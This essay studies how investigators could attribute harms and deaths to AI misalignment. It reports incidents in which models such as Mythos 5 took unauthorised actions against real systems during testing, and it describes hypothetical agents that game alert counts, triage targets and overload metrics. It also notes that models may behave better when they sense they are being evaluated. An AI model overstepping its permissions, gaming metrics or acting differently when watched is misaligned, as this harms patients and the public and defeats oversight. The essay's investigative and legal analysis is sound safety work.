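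A good objection to this reading is that the hints may never have corrected the belief. The model could write that a target "might be real" and still rate that as very unlikely. At one point Mythos 5 put the probability at 5%, and when researchers challenged it for going ahead anyway, it cut the figure to 1 or 2%. In another version of the experiment, researchers asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It said they might in 17% of runs with the added evidence and 10% without, and the margins of error overlap. The jump from 11% to 88% therefore probably exaggerates how much the model's view changed. If so, the charge of recklessness is weaker but doesn't go away, because even a 5% chance of attacking a stranger's systems is worth checking.

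The result was different for Claude Opus 4.7. It had already identified the target as real, so further evidence of that made no difference. But it had treated the target as part of the exercise, and clues about authorisation changed its behaviour.

| Model | Change to the transcript | How often the model went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | About 45% |
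| Mythos 5 | An outright statement that it was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | About 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

The rates count different acts for each model, so they can be compared within a model but not between the two. For Opus 4.7, a false belief about permission explains most of what happened. Anthropic still calls Opus 4.7 reckless, because the model raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of reruns. Its conduct looks more like a mistake than Mythos 5's does, and its failure to ask looks like the misaligned part.

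The internal research model's good behaviour was harder to reproduce. When researchers re-ran it from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, may have been luck. Anthropic notes that a low chance of stopping at any one point can still add up if the decisions are independent. With a 5.5% chance in every ten actions, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred, but if the decisions are correlated, it might never stop.

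A death usually leaves one log, which records only one of the ways the system might have acted. At the clinic, an investigator would re-run the evening a hundred times as it happened, and a hundred times with the patient truthfully reporting that she had missed her tablets and felt ill. If the agent closes the alert 90 times with the lie and 85 with the truth, the lie explains very little. If closures fall from 90 to 5, the agent made a mistake. If they fall from 90 to 40, the lie mattered, but so did something else.

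Ruling out the lie would not prove that the agent was gaming its alert count. To test that, the investigator would need to edit something tied to the suspected motive, such as the number of open alerts the agent can see, while holding the patient's condition constant. If the agent closes more alerts when the number is high, that is direct evidence of gaming.

### What resampling cannot settle

An edited transcript is an artificial situation. In Anthropic's longer reruns, another Claude model invented the outside systems' responses, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a badly calibrated grader is likely to be wrong in the same way in both conditions.

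A bigger difficulty is that reruns start partway through, with the model's earlier conduct still in its context, and this seems to affect the results a lot. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. A rerun therefore partly measures the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing. For example, an agent that has closed alerts all evening may close the next one for that reason alone.

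Starting from scratch avoids the momentum but requires a simulated world. Anthropic built one based on these incidents, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In all of those runs, the model correctly treated something about the situation as fake. A simulation can't show how a model behaves when it correctly thinks the people are real, and nobody can repeat the experiment on real patients.

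### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal states directly. Anthropic used one tool that describes internal activity in a paragraph of text, and another that measures how closely the activity resembles what normally precedes a given word. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the description of its internal activity contained a signal that the environment was real. When the model wrote confidently about a simulation, internal activity associated with words like "perhaps" was also slightly more common, appearing at 11.6% of positions in the text against 8.2% in a comparison sample.

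These effects are small, the instruments are unreliable, and the descriptive tool's output is sometimes fabricated. In 4% of the replies where the model wrote that its actions were harmless, the tool repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for example as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the phrase may only describe the text. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own.

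In principle, evidence from inside the model should matter more than any other. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that need not be observable. If that is right, everything a model does or writes is indirect evidence of misalignment, and only examining its internal computations could provide direct evidence. For now, the tools for doing so are too weak to support a finding about a death unless the other evidence already supports the same conclusion.

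### The September verdict and the setup error

In September Anthropic named two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model shows biased reasoning when it interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness when it keeps pursuing its task even though this could do harm. The company found both in differing degrees across the incidents and was most concerned about Mythos 5. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence.

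Investigators can't find out where the disposition came from by re-running a finished model. Anthropic found no single root cause in the training of Mythos 5, but it did find that leaving out certain exercises contributed. In these exercises, the task is impossible and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model and released the one trained without them. When researchers later trained a version with a broader set of such exercises, it averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

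The Next Web instead interprets the same findings as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures, because all four incidents took place in exercises from one contractor. It says Mythos 5 behaved "exactly as instructed, on a false premise it defended against contrary evidence".

Much of the evidence supports this. Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause and believes nothing would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. The setup also gave the models no way to quit. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but another configuration error prevented it. When researchers re-ran the internal research model with permission to quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its original target.

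But the setup error need not be the only necessary cause. Anthropic uses "biased reasoning" to mean, more or less, defending a false premise against contrary evidence. The Next Web describes the system doing this, even though it plays down the fault.

This kind of behaviour evidently does not require an accidental internet connection, because it also occurred in a separate incident where the access was deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had given Mythos 5 internet access for its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions, as Anthropic acknowledged in August. Lemieux and Abouzeid report 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, by agents built on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, both sets of tests involved cybersecurity tasks and models without their usual safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in a clinic.

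The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been aware that they were being evaluated. If awareness explains the improvement, a model might pass every rerun after a death and still be dangerous to the next patient.

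### Who does the investigating

A developer usually holds the model, the transcripts and the training data, and has a stake in the answer. Blaming the setup shifts the fault to a contractor and suggests an easy fix, while a finding of misalignment casts doubt on the company's other products. Anthropic revised its verdict against that interest, which is a reason to take the revision seriously. It also concluded that its newer models are better and that current training methods can probably fix the problem, and both conclusions serve its interests. Irregular, the contractor, has the opposite stake and was still conducting its own investigation when Axios published *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

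In July METR proposed that independent researchers lead such investigations, or at least review them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026), METR wants the researchers to establish what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without particular parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

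Outside investigators have had much less than this. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They looked mainly at one week in July. Earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope, according to the summary reprinted by beSpacific (2026). They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away, and this ruled out the belief-correction test. After a death, preserving the exact version of the model is as urgent as preserving the log.

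Control over publication is a separate problem. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Anthropic has since given METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) describes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. This addresses the complaint about access but raises questions about independence.

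METR also agreed to investigate the four Claude incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial term was eight weeks, which could have ended in early November if it began when Anthropic announced it. In late November, METR's list of publications, *Updates* (2026), included no report on the incidents, but it also omitted METR's August report on OpenAI, so an unlisted report may exist. Unless one does, the finding of biased reasoning and recklessness remains Anthropic's judgement of its own models.

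## Asking whether an aligned system would have prevented the death

Suppose reruns show that the clinic's agent closed the alert because training had rewarded a low alert count, and that the patient's lie had little effect on that decision. This would not yet show that closing the alert caused her death, because she might have died even with a nurse beside her.

Courts usually answer this kind of question with the but-for test, under which conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in the tort and criminal law of English-speaking countries. The speaker in *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, a talk published by the Federal Court of Australia, argues that causation should never mean anything else. The test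 also fits ordinary speech. Robertson points out in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* that someone who drops a shoe and asks "Did I wake you?" wants to know whether the other person would otherwise have stayed asleep.

### Correcting only the fault

The answer depends on how one describes the conduct. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, the driving trivially passes the test, since a parked car hits nobody. Wright (2001) argues in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that the question has to be about the faulty aspect of the conduct, here the excess speed. Some prominent legal scholars preferred to ask about the conduct as a whole. Wright objects that this makes the causal question almost empty, and reports that courts have clearly rejected it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, courts only "occasionally and inconsistently" excuse defendants because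 the faulty aspect made no difference.

Whatever courts do in practice, an investigator of AI deaths needs to ask whether the AI's misalignment caused the death, as well as whether the AI did. The first question concerns only the faulty aspect of the AI's conduct and the second concerns the conduct as a whole, so they can have different answers.

Robertson sets out a procedure for negligence cases that keeps the fault in focus:

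1. Identify the injury.
2. Identify the conduct that was allegedly negligent.
3. Imagine that conduct corrected just far enough to remove the negligence, "changing nothing else".
4. Ask whether the injury would probably have been avoided.

The corrected driver keeps to a safe speed rather than driving at walking pace or staying at home. If he would have hit the pedestrian even at a safe speed, his speeding did not cause the injury. Robertson also describes a man who hurts himself by using a product dangerously and sues because it carried no warning. If he admits that he would not have read one, he will probably lose, because a warning would not have prevented the injury.

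When misalignment is the suspected fault, the test replaces the real system with an aligned substitute, which has the same abilities, information and permissions but lacks the misaligned disposition. In the clinic case, the patient still lies to the substitute, the manager has still ignored the warning, and the patient's heart is just as weak. The only difference is that the substitute has no disposition to favor a low alert count.

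An aligned substitute could still make mistakes, such as being deceived by a lie. And if the original system failed only through inability, as Uber's self-driving system did in Tempe, aligning it would not have prevented the death.

The result also depends on when the substitute takes over. For a single death, the best time is the moment of the decision under investigation, which at the clinic is when the alert arrives. If the substitute had been running for a month, the nurses would have been busier, the manager would have had no warning to ignore, and the patient might already have been in hospital. If a speeding driver had kept to the limit all morning, he would have reached the crossing after the pedestrian had left it, but few people would say that his speed an hour earlier caused the collision. If closing an earlier alert did deprive the patient of treatment, the investigator can test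 that decision separately.

Investigators then need to estimate how likely the substitute was to call the nurse and how likely the nurse was to save the patient. Reruns help with the first estimate, but the second needs medical evidence. Suppose investigators re-run the evening a hundred times with the number of open alerts hidden, and the agent calls the nurse in 80 runs. Suppose also that 60% of patients in her condition survive if a nurse comes in time. If the two chances are independent, an aligned system would have had a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) of saving her. A civil court that requires more than 50% would reject the claim, even though each step was more likely than not to succeed. An investigator who is free to report a probability can report the 48%.

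Hiding the number imitates the substitute imperfectly, because training may have left a habit of closing alerts even when the count is hidden. The 20 runs without a call could reflect that habit or ordinary errors. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, identifies the second possibility as a general obstacle to proving causation. Even a well-designed and properly trained agent sometimes makes mistakes, so proving a fault in the training does not show that a sound agent would have avoided the harm.

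### Four baselines

The aligned substitute is one of several things people compare an AI system with, and they often switch comparisons without noticing. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, explains why this matters with an example adapted from the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets stomach ache. His wife compares tonight with other nights and blames the parsnips, while his doctor compares him with other men and blames the ulcer. They don't disagree, because they are answering different questions. Broadbent proposes that in court the choice of comparison is a matter of law, and whether the defendant's breach makes the difference is then a matter of fact. Outside court, the purpose of the inquiry can determine which comparison to use.

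In another invented case, a hospital uses an AI triage system to decide which emergency patients doctors see first. The system is much better than the nurses at spotting who is in danger, and this ability would save 100 lives a year. But its developer trained it to keep the average wait short, and it games this target by moving quick, minor cases ahead of some very sick patients who would take hours to treat. Twenty of those very sick patients die as a result. The patients with minor cases would have survived either way. That year, 220 emergency patients die in total.

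| Baseline | Deaths under it | Result for the real system, with 220 deaths | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (the hospital's usual nurse triage) | 300 | 80 lives saved | Is the hospital better off with the system? |
| Aligned substitute | 200 | 20 deaths caused | How many people died of misalignment? |
| Best available alternative system | 210 | 10 more deaths | Should the hospital have bought another product? |
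| Competent humans, fully staffed | 280 | 60 lives saved | Did the system do worse than good professionals would have? |

It is true both that the system saved 80 lives and that its misalignment killed 20 people. The developer will probably quote the first figure, while the bereaved families will probably quote the second. A report that gives only one of them should state the baseline used.

A hospital deciding whether to switch the system off today is right to compare it with having no AI, but that comparison is a poor way to look for misalignment. Suppose 12 of the 20 patients were so hard to diagnose that the nurses would not have saved them either. Compared with having no AI, the system caused none of those 12 deaths. But it identified how ill those patients were and still put them at the back of the queue, and an aligned system in its place would have saved them.

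A developer might find some legal support for preferring this baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts do not treat an act as a cause of harm if it lowered the probability of that harm, even if the harm would not have happened without the act. Installing the triage system lowered the risk for emergency patients as a group, but the gaming raised it for the very sick. The argument therefore works only if the act is the installation, which again confuses the conduct with its faulty aspect.

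In cases about product design, lawyers compare the product with the best available alternative. Herbosch explains that under a common American test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The alternative could be an AI system with different training, a design with better human oversight, or a product without AI. But a product that lacks the AI system's particular advantages may not count as reasonable.

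This baseline has two weaknesses as a test of cause. Even if ten fewer patients would have died that year with a rival product, the patient whose family is suing might still have died. Wright criticises two legal scholars for conflating whether a design would have lowered the risk beforehand with whether its absence contributed to an injury that has happened. The baseline also misses faults that a whole industry shares. If every triage product on the market games its waiting times equally badly, the best alternative does no better than the real system, so the comparison would suggest that misalignment caused no deaths.

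The natural standard for professionals is what a competent human would do. If a hospital is at fault for relying on AI, the outcome should be compared with what would have happened had staff done the work themselves. Herbosch points out that the harm might have occurred anyway, since people make errors too. Professionals may also be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group whose finding is reported in Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. If the gaming system were the only one available, a hospital that kept fully staffed nurse triage would lose 60 more patients a year than if it used the system. Using a misaligned system could then be the careful choice, though the system would still have killed 20 people whom an aligned one would have saved.

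### More than one cause can pass

The Ninth Circuit's *Civil Rights Title VII Disparate Treatment Because of Defined*, a model instruction for US juries in discrimination cases, describes the but-for test as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes. If one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, both failures may be but-for causes of the crash.

At the clinic, an investigator would correct each person's conduct separately and leave the rest alone:

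- The agent stops gaming its count, and the nurse is probably called.
- The manager acts on the warning a week earlier and switches off automatic closing. The nurse is called.
- The patient tells the truth. If the reruns are right, the agent closes the alert anyway.

If the nurse would have saved her, the agent's misalignment and the manager's negligence both caused the death, and the patient's lie did not. Proving that the customer was careless therefore does not disprove misalignment by the company's system, or vice versa. Courts usually hold each party fully liable in such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives a British example from the Taskforce's final statement, in which a National Health Service trust buys a defective diagnostic tool. The trust could not escape liability to an injured patient by blaming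 the developer, though it could seek a contribution from them afterwards.

The same test applies to misuse. In the earlier poisoning case, suppose the model detected the real request behind the fictional framing and supplied the recipe anyway. The user's decision to kill is a but-for cause, because the victim would have lived without it. The model's misalignment is also a but-for cause if an aligned substitute would have refused and the user had no other source. This holds however a court treats the user's deliberate intervening act. But if the user had the same recipe in a library book, the model's compliance was not a but-for cause, even though it was misaligned.

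When either of two faults would have been enough on its own to cause the death, the test can also rule out both as causes, so investigators need a different test.

### When the substitute is hard to define

It may not be possible to remove a misaligned disposition without also changing what the system can do. Training that rewarded the clinic's agent for closing alerts quickly may have taught it both to game the count and to recognise false alarms. An agent trained without that reward might never game the count, but it might send nurses to false alarms all night, so that they reach the patient too late. The facts about the real agent don't determine whether this other agent is the aligned system it should be compared with.

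Developers sometimes already have a model that could roughly stand in for the aligned system, such as the versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained with exercises in accepting failure. But such a version may keep some of the misaligned disposition and may also differ in ability from the original. Investigators would have to measure both before using it as a comparison.

Even without this difficulty, there can be more than one way to correct a fault. Broadbent imagines a country where being very drunk on the pavement breaches a duty to other road users. Jane walks home drunk, and Richard's car swerves off the road and hits her. She would still have been hit if she had been sober, but not if she had stayed drunk in the pub. Either change would remove her breach, which consisted of being both drunk and on the pavement. Broadbent thinks the appropriate comparison keeps Jane walking home drunk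 and removes only Richard's swerve.

The clinic case involves a similar choice between two corrected agents. One ignores the alert count but might still accept the patient's lie. The other gives enough weight to her health to double-check what she says, and might call the nurse. Taking away the agent's power to close alerts would also have saved her, but that corrects its permissions and not its disposition. By Robertson's rule, the agent that ignores the count is the better substitute because it requires a smaller change. An investigator could still try both. If both would have saved the patient, the choice does not affect the verdict. If only one would have, the report should give both results and say that the answer depends on what one means by an aligned agent.

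### Failing to act

Many deaths involving AI will result from something the system failed to do. The but-for test alone does not separate the agent's failure from other people's, because the patient would also have lived if a neighbour had knocked or a rival company had sold the clinic a better agent. The law distinguishes them by who had a duty to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people are not usually liable for failing to prevent a harm. The exceptions depend on a person's status, whether they had undertaken to help, or whether they had caused the danger.

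The clinic had agreed to monitor its patients and gave that task to the agent, so calling a nurse is a reasonable baseline. A baseline is harder to find for a general-purpose chatbot when a user who wants a recipe mentions chest pain in passing. The best source is the developer's documents from before the death. If they required the chatbot to urge such users to get help, the aligned substitute would have done so, provided it could recognise the danger. If they don't cover the case, the investigator has to decide what the developer would have wanted, and should say that this was a judgement.

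Some apparent omissions are closer to actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts often treat stopping a lifeguard from reaching a swimmer as a cause of the drowning, not just a failure to help. If the wrist monitor's alert would have reached a nurse automatically had the agent not closed it, the agent interfered in much the same way. If a nurse would have heard only if the agent called, the agent failed to help. Imagining an aligned system in the agent's place gives the same answer in both cases, but a court might treat them differently.

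### Deaths that were coming anyway

Everyone dies eventually, so a system can only delay a death. If the nurse had come, the patient at the clinic might have lived another ten years or died the following Tuesday. Either way, she would have survived that night if the alert had stayed open, so the but-for test alone treats the two cases alike.

When someone merely hastened a harm that was about to happen, courts sometimes allow the defence that the act avoided a greater evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as puzzling, because it seems to make causation a matter of degree. For a count of deaths, it is simpler to fix a period in advance and ask whether the person would otherwise have been alive at the end of it. If the period is a year, a death brought forward by ten years would count, but one brought forward by six days would not.

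Any such period is arbitrary, and six days can matter a great deal to a family, so the report should also estimate how much life each person lost. If 10 of the 20 triage patients would have died within a month and the other 10 would have lived for 20 years, a count of 20 deaths is correct but makes the harm look more uniform than it was.

### A study that put the question to a language model

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* applied a but-for test to many incidents at once, most of them known from news reports. The study began with 1,256 incidents from the public AI Incident Database. Its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to select 286 that happened at work and match them with job tasks. This left 214 incidents and 482 pairings of a task with an incident.

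In this study, misalignment means a mismatch with workers' preferences, which the researchers measured on 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative or practical. For each pair, the model answered two questions about the news reports, such as whether the AI was too imaginative and whether the incident would still have occurred if it had been practical. The researchers recorded misalignment as a cause if the model answered yes to the first question and no to the second, and surveyed workers had preferred a practical system for that task.

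By this method, misaligned AI caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%. The share was 97% in the legal sector, where a typical incident involved a lawyer's AI tool inventing court cases. To check the method, two researchers reviewed the model's answers for 100 incidents and marked whether they agreed. The model agreed closely with their joint view, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.87 between the two researchers.

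But the researchers had already seen the answers they were judging, and they relied on the same news reports as the model. Nobody observed what would have happened with a different system. High agreement means the answers seemed plausible to careful readers, and the study acknowledges that its approach "cannot definitively establish causation".

The 84% is also inflated as an estimate of how often misalignment causes incidents. When matching incidents to tasks, the researchers kept only tasks where the model rated AI use as the main source of the incident, not a partial one. An incident then counted if at least one of its tasks involved an unwanted trait. The researchers had also excluded malicious uses such as fraud at the start, so the study cannot show how often misuse was the cause instead.

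The traits themselves are also a problem. The most common fault, found in 59% of the misaligned cases, was that the AI was "basic" when workers needed it to be "precise". The instructions to the model define "precise" as highly skilled and "basic" as fast and simple even if less perfect. The model therefore had to judge, more or less, whether a more skilful system would have avoided the error. Often it would, but a more skilful system can't serve as the aligned substitute, which has to be equal in ability to the original. Many of these cases would count as mistakes under a definition of misalignment based on disposition.

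The study attributes 74% of the misaligned cases to developers, although its counts, 293 of 378, come to 78%. The evidence is a survey of what developers would want an AI system to be like for each task, which does not establish what the makers of the systems in the incidents intended.

Researchers could adapt the method for deaths by changing the second question. They would ask the model whether the person would still have died if an equally capable system, with the same information, had not been pursuing its target at that person's expense. They could first try the question on incidents that someone has already rerun with the suspected motive removed, and compare the model's answers with the results.

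## Handling deaths with more than one sufficient cause

Comparing an AI system with an aligned substitute gives a misleading answer when something else would have killed the person anyway. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent balances a region's electricity grid. Its developer trained it to keep the number of recorded overloads low, and it games this target by disconnecting busy lines, including some that its instructions forbid it to cut. At 2:00 one morning, it opens a switch on the only line to a hospital. At the same instant, an outside attacker who knows nothing about the agent opens another switch on that line. Either switch alone would cut the power. The hospital's backup generator is out of order, and a patient on a ventilator dies at 2:06.

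An aligned agent would have left its switch closed, but the patient would still have died because the attacker opened another. The agent's misalignment is therefore not a but-for cause. Neither is the attack, since the agent would have cut the power without it. The broken generator is a but-for cause, because a working one would have saved her. An investigator who relied on the but-for test alone would blame the hospital's maintenance and clear both the agent and the attacker.

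Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, use "duplication" for cases in which two or more sufficient sets of conditions operate together, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. In pre-emption, one cause produces the result before the other can. For example, a woman drinks a lethal dose of poison, and someone beheads her with an axe while the poison is still spreading. The axe killed her, although the poison would otherwise have done so.

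The blackout becomes a case of pre-emption if the attacker's switch is on a timer. The agent cuts the power at 2:00, the patient dies at 2:06, and the attacker's switch opens at 2:10. If the agent had behaved well, she would have died at about 2:16. Again, neither the agent nor the attacker passes the but-for test for her death that night, but only the agent caused it.

### Attempts to repair the but-for test

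Investigators could try to fix the but-for test by describing the death more precisely. With an aligned agent the patient would not have died at 2:06, so the agent is a but-for cause of her death at that minute. This doesn't help with the simultaneous blackout, where she would have died at 2:06 in any case. It also allows irrelevant facts to count as causes. Wright and Puppe point out that anything becomes a cause once someone adds it to the description of the injury, even the fact that the victim was wearing a hat. And if investigators count only people who would otherwise have been alive at the end of a fixed period, as the previous section suggested, they will still exclude this patient, because she would have lived only ten minutes longer.

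Another repair is to test the agent and the attacker as a group. If neither had acted, the patient would have lived, so the group passes. But the group would still pass if it included something irrelevant, such as the hospital's gift shop. In the blackout with the timer, the group includes an attacker whose switch opened four minutes after the patient died.

### The NESS test

In 1959 the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a weaker kind of necessity. A condition counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result, even if other sufficient sets were present. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, developed this into a general test and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Ingeborg Puppe had independently reached much the same test in Germany. Wright and Puppe regard the but-for test as a special case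 of NESS that works when there was only one sufficient set.

An investigator can apply the NESS test in three steps:

1. From the conditions that actually held, choose a set that includes the suspected cause and was enough to produce the death. Leave out rival causes if the set is sufficient without them.
2. Check that every condition in the set held at the moment when it had to do its work.
3. Take the suspected cause out of the set. If the remaining conditions are not enough, it was a cause.

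Wright and Puppe argue that leaving a rival cause out of the chosen set doesn't mean pretending that it didn't exist, and that the investigator must still check whether it stopped the set from being complete. The check on timing is meant to establish this.

For the simultaneous blackout, the set contains the agent's open switch, the broken generator and a living patient who could not breathe without her ventilator. Together these were enough to kill her, but the generator and the patient's condition would not have been enough without the agent's switch, because the attacker's switch isn't in the set. The agent's misaligned act was therefore a cause of her death. Replacing the agent's switch with the attacker's in the set shows that the attack was a cause too.

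In the blackout with the timer, the agent passes as before. The attacker's set fails the timing check because it requires the patient to be alive at 2:10, and the patient was already dead. If the attacker had acted first, the results would be reversed. The agent's misalignment would then have caused nothing that night, though it would remain just as dangerous.

The test also works when no one's action was enough on its own. Suppose that no one opens a switch, but the line shuts down automatically once it carries 20 megawatts of extra load. The misaligned agent diverts 10 megawatts onto it, the attacker switches on equipment that draws another 10, and a careless factory manager adds 10 more by restarting a furnace without permission. The line would still have shut down if any one of them had added nothing. The agent's load and the attacker's are together enough to shut it down, but the attacker's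 alone is not, so the agent was a cause. By the same reasoning, so were the attacker and the manager.

| Blackout | Passes the but-for test | Passes the NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| Both switches open at once | Neither | Agent and attacker |
| Attacker's switch opens after the death | Neither | Agent only |
| Three loads, any two of which are enough | None of the three | Agent, attacker and manager |

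A report on such a death should give the results of both tests because they serve different purposes. The NESS test shows that misalignment contributed to the patient's death in all three blackouts. The but-for test shows that fixing the agent alone would not have saved her in any of them, which matters to a regulator choosing what to fix.

Real outages may be less clear-cut. If the attacker's switch had opened at 2:03, the power would already have been off but the patient would still have been alive. When something stops a protective process, Wright and Puppe count as causes only the conditions that first irrevocably guaranteed its failure. The agent's open switch did not quite do that, because an engineer could have closed it again. If an engineer did close it at 2:04 and the ventilator stayed off, the attack clearly mattered. Investigators therefore need logs accurate to the second and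 a record of every attempt to restore power.

### Writing the test as equations

Computer scientists have tried to make these judgements precise with structural models. Each event becomes a variable, usually 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and an equation states how it depends on other events. When both switches open at once, and the generator's failure is taken as background, the model needs only one equation:

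Death = Agent or Attacker

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the most influential definition of this kind in 2005. It repairs the but-for test, although *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) notes that one of Pearl's strategies for defending his account of causation starts from the intuition behind NESS. Roughly, the definition counts an event as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some permitted change to the other variables. If Attacker is set to 0, the death depends on the agent, so the agent was a cause. Setting Agent to 0 shows in the same way that the attacker was also a cause.

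Not every change is permitted, and the blackout with the timer shows why. Its equations follow a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first:

- Killed by agent's outage = Agent
- Killed by attacker's outage = Attacker and not killed by agent's outage
- Death = killed by agent's outage or killed by attacker's outage

Showing that the attack was a cause requires imagining that the agent left its switch closed. Halpern and Pearl require that the attack would then still produce the death when any of the other variables is set back to its actual value. The variable for whether the attacker's outage killed her has an actual value of 0, because it did not. If that variable is set back to 0 while the agent's switch stays closed, she lives, so the attack was not a cause. But the model gives this result only because whoever wrote "and not killed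 by agent's outage" into it already knew which outage came first.

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates the NESS test itself into equations. An event is a direct cause if it completes a sufficient set of actual values, and causes can be linked into chains. If the agent leaves its switch closed and the attacker kills the patient at 2:10, this version counts the agent's good behaviour as a cause of her death, because it kept her alive until the attack. Beckers calls the equivalent result for the rock-throwers "unacceptable".

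Beckers therefore adds a counterfactual condition. An event is a cause if a chain of NESS links connects it to the outcome and some alternative to the event would not have produced the outcome through the same chain or part of it. The agent's good behaviour isn't a cause of the patient's death, because opening the switch instead would also have killed her through part of the same chain.

The reference to chains can change whether an act counts as a cause. Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier required that the alternative not cause the outcome by any route. Under that requirement, a trainee assassin's shot is not a cause of the victim's death if a supervisor stands ready to shoot should the trainee lose his nerve. Under the revised definition it is a cause, since holding fire would have led to the death only by way of the supervisor. For the three blackouts, the revised definition gives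 the same results as the ordinary NESS test.

### Degree of responsibility

All of these definitions give a yes or no answer. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a number, the degree of responsibility, which is 1/(1+k) for a cause and 0 for anything else, where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the cause.

For the three loads of 10 megawatts, the agent's load becomes decisive if either the attacker or the manager adds nothing. One change is enough, so k is 1 and the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The attacker and the manager also get 1/2. The figure depends on where the line's limit lies:

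| Extra load that shuts down the line | Changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 megawatts | 0 | 1 |
| 20 megawatts | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 megawatts | 2 | 1/3 |

These numbers measure how far each event was from making the difference by itself. With a limit of 20 megawatts they add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of the death, and dividing a toll among its causes requires another method. "Responsibility" is a misleading name for them, because the formula doesn't include anyone's intentions or carelessness.

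### Contributors too small to matter

Suppose instead that the agent diverts 20 megawatts onto the line, which is enough to shut it down, and a bakery adds 1 megawatt by turning on its ovens. Wright would call the bakery a cause because the agent added at least 19 megawatts, and a set of conditions that includes only that fact about the agent's contribution needs the bakery's 1 megawatt to reach the limit. Puppe disagrees, even in their joint article, and holds that a contribution that was not enough alone cannot be a cause when another was enough alone.

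The formal measure doesn't help much here. If the model allows the agent's load to take any value, a single change from 20 megawatts to 19 makes the bakery decisive. By Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, the bakery is then a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The attacker, who added ten times as much load, has the same degree of responsibility because the formula depends on the number of changes, not their size.

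Weigand (2019), a practising lawyer, warns in *Tort Law* that causal sets let courts find causation when a defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause of the harm nor sufficient for it. Weigand calls this "an unacceptable dilution" of the link that legal responsibility requires. On this view, the but-for test works well in most cases with several causes, and courts should confine any looser standard to narrow exceptions.

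Wright argues that a trivial contribution is still a factual cause, and that a separate legal rule generally excuses whoever made it. This is reasonable for a court, but a database of deaths caused by AI has no such rule unless its creators write one. Without it, they could list any system that contributed even trivially to a death. They would do better to adopt Puppe's narrower test or set a minimum contribution in advance.

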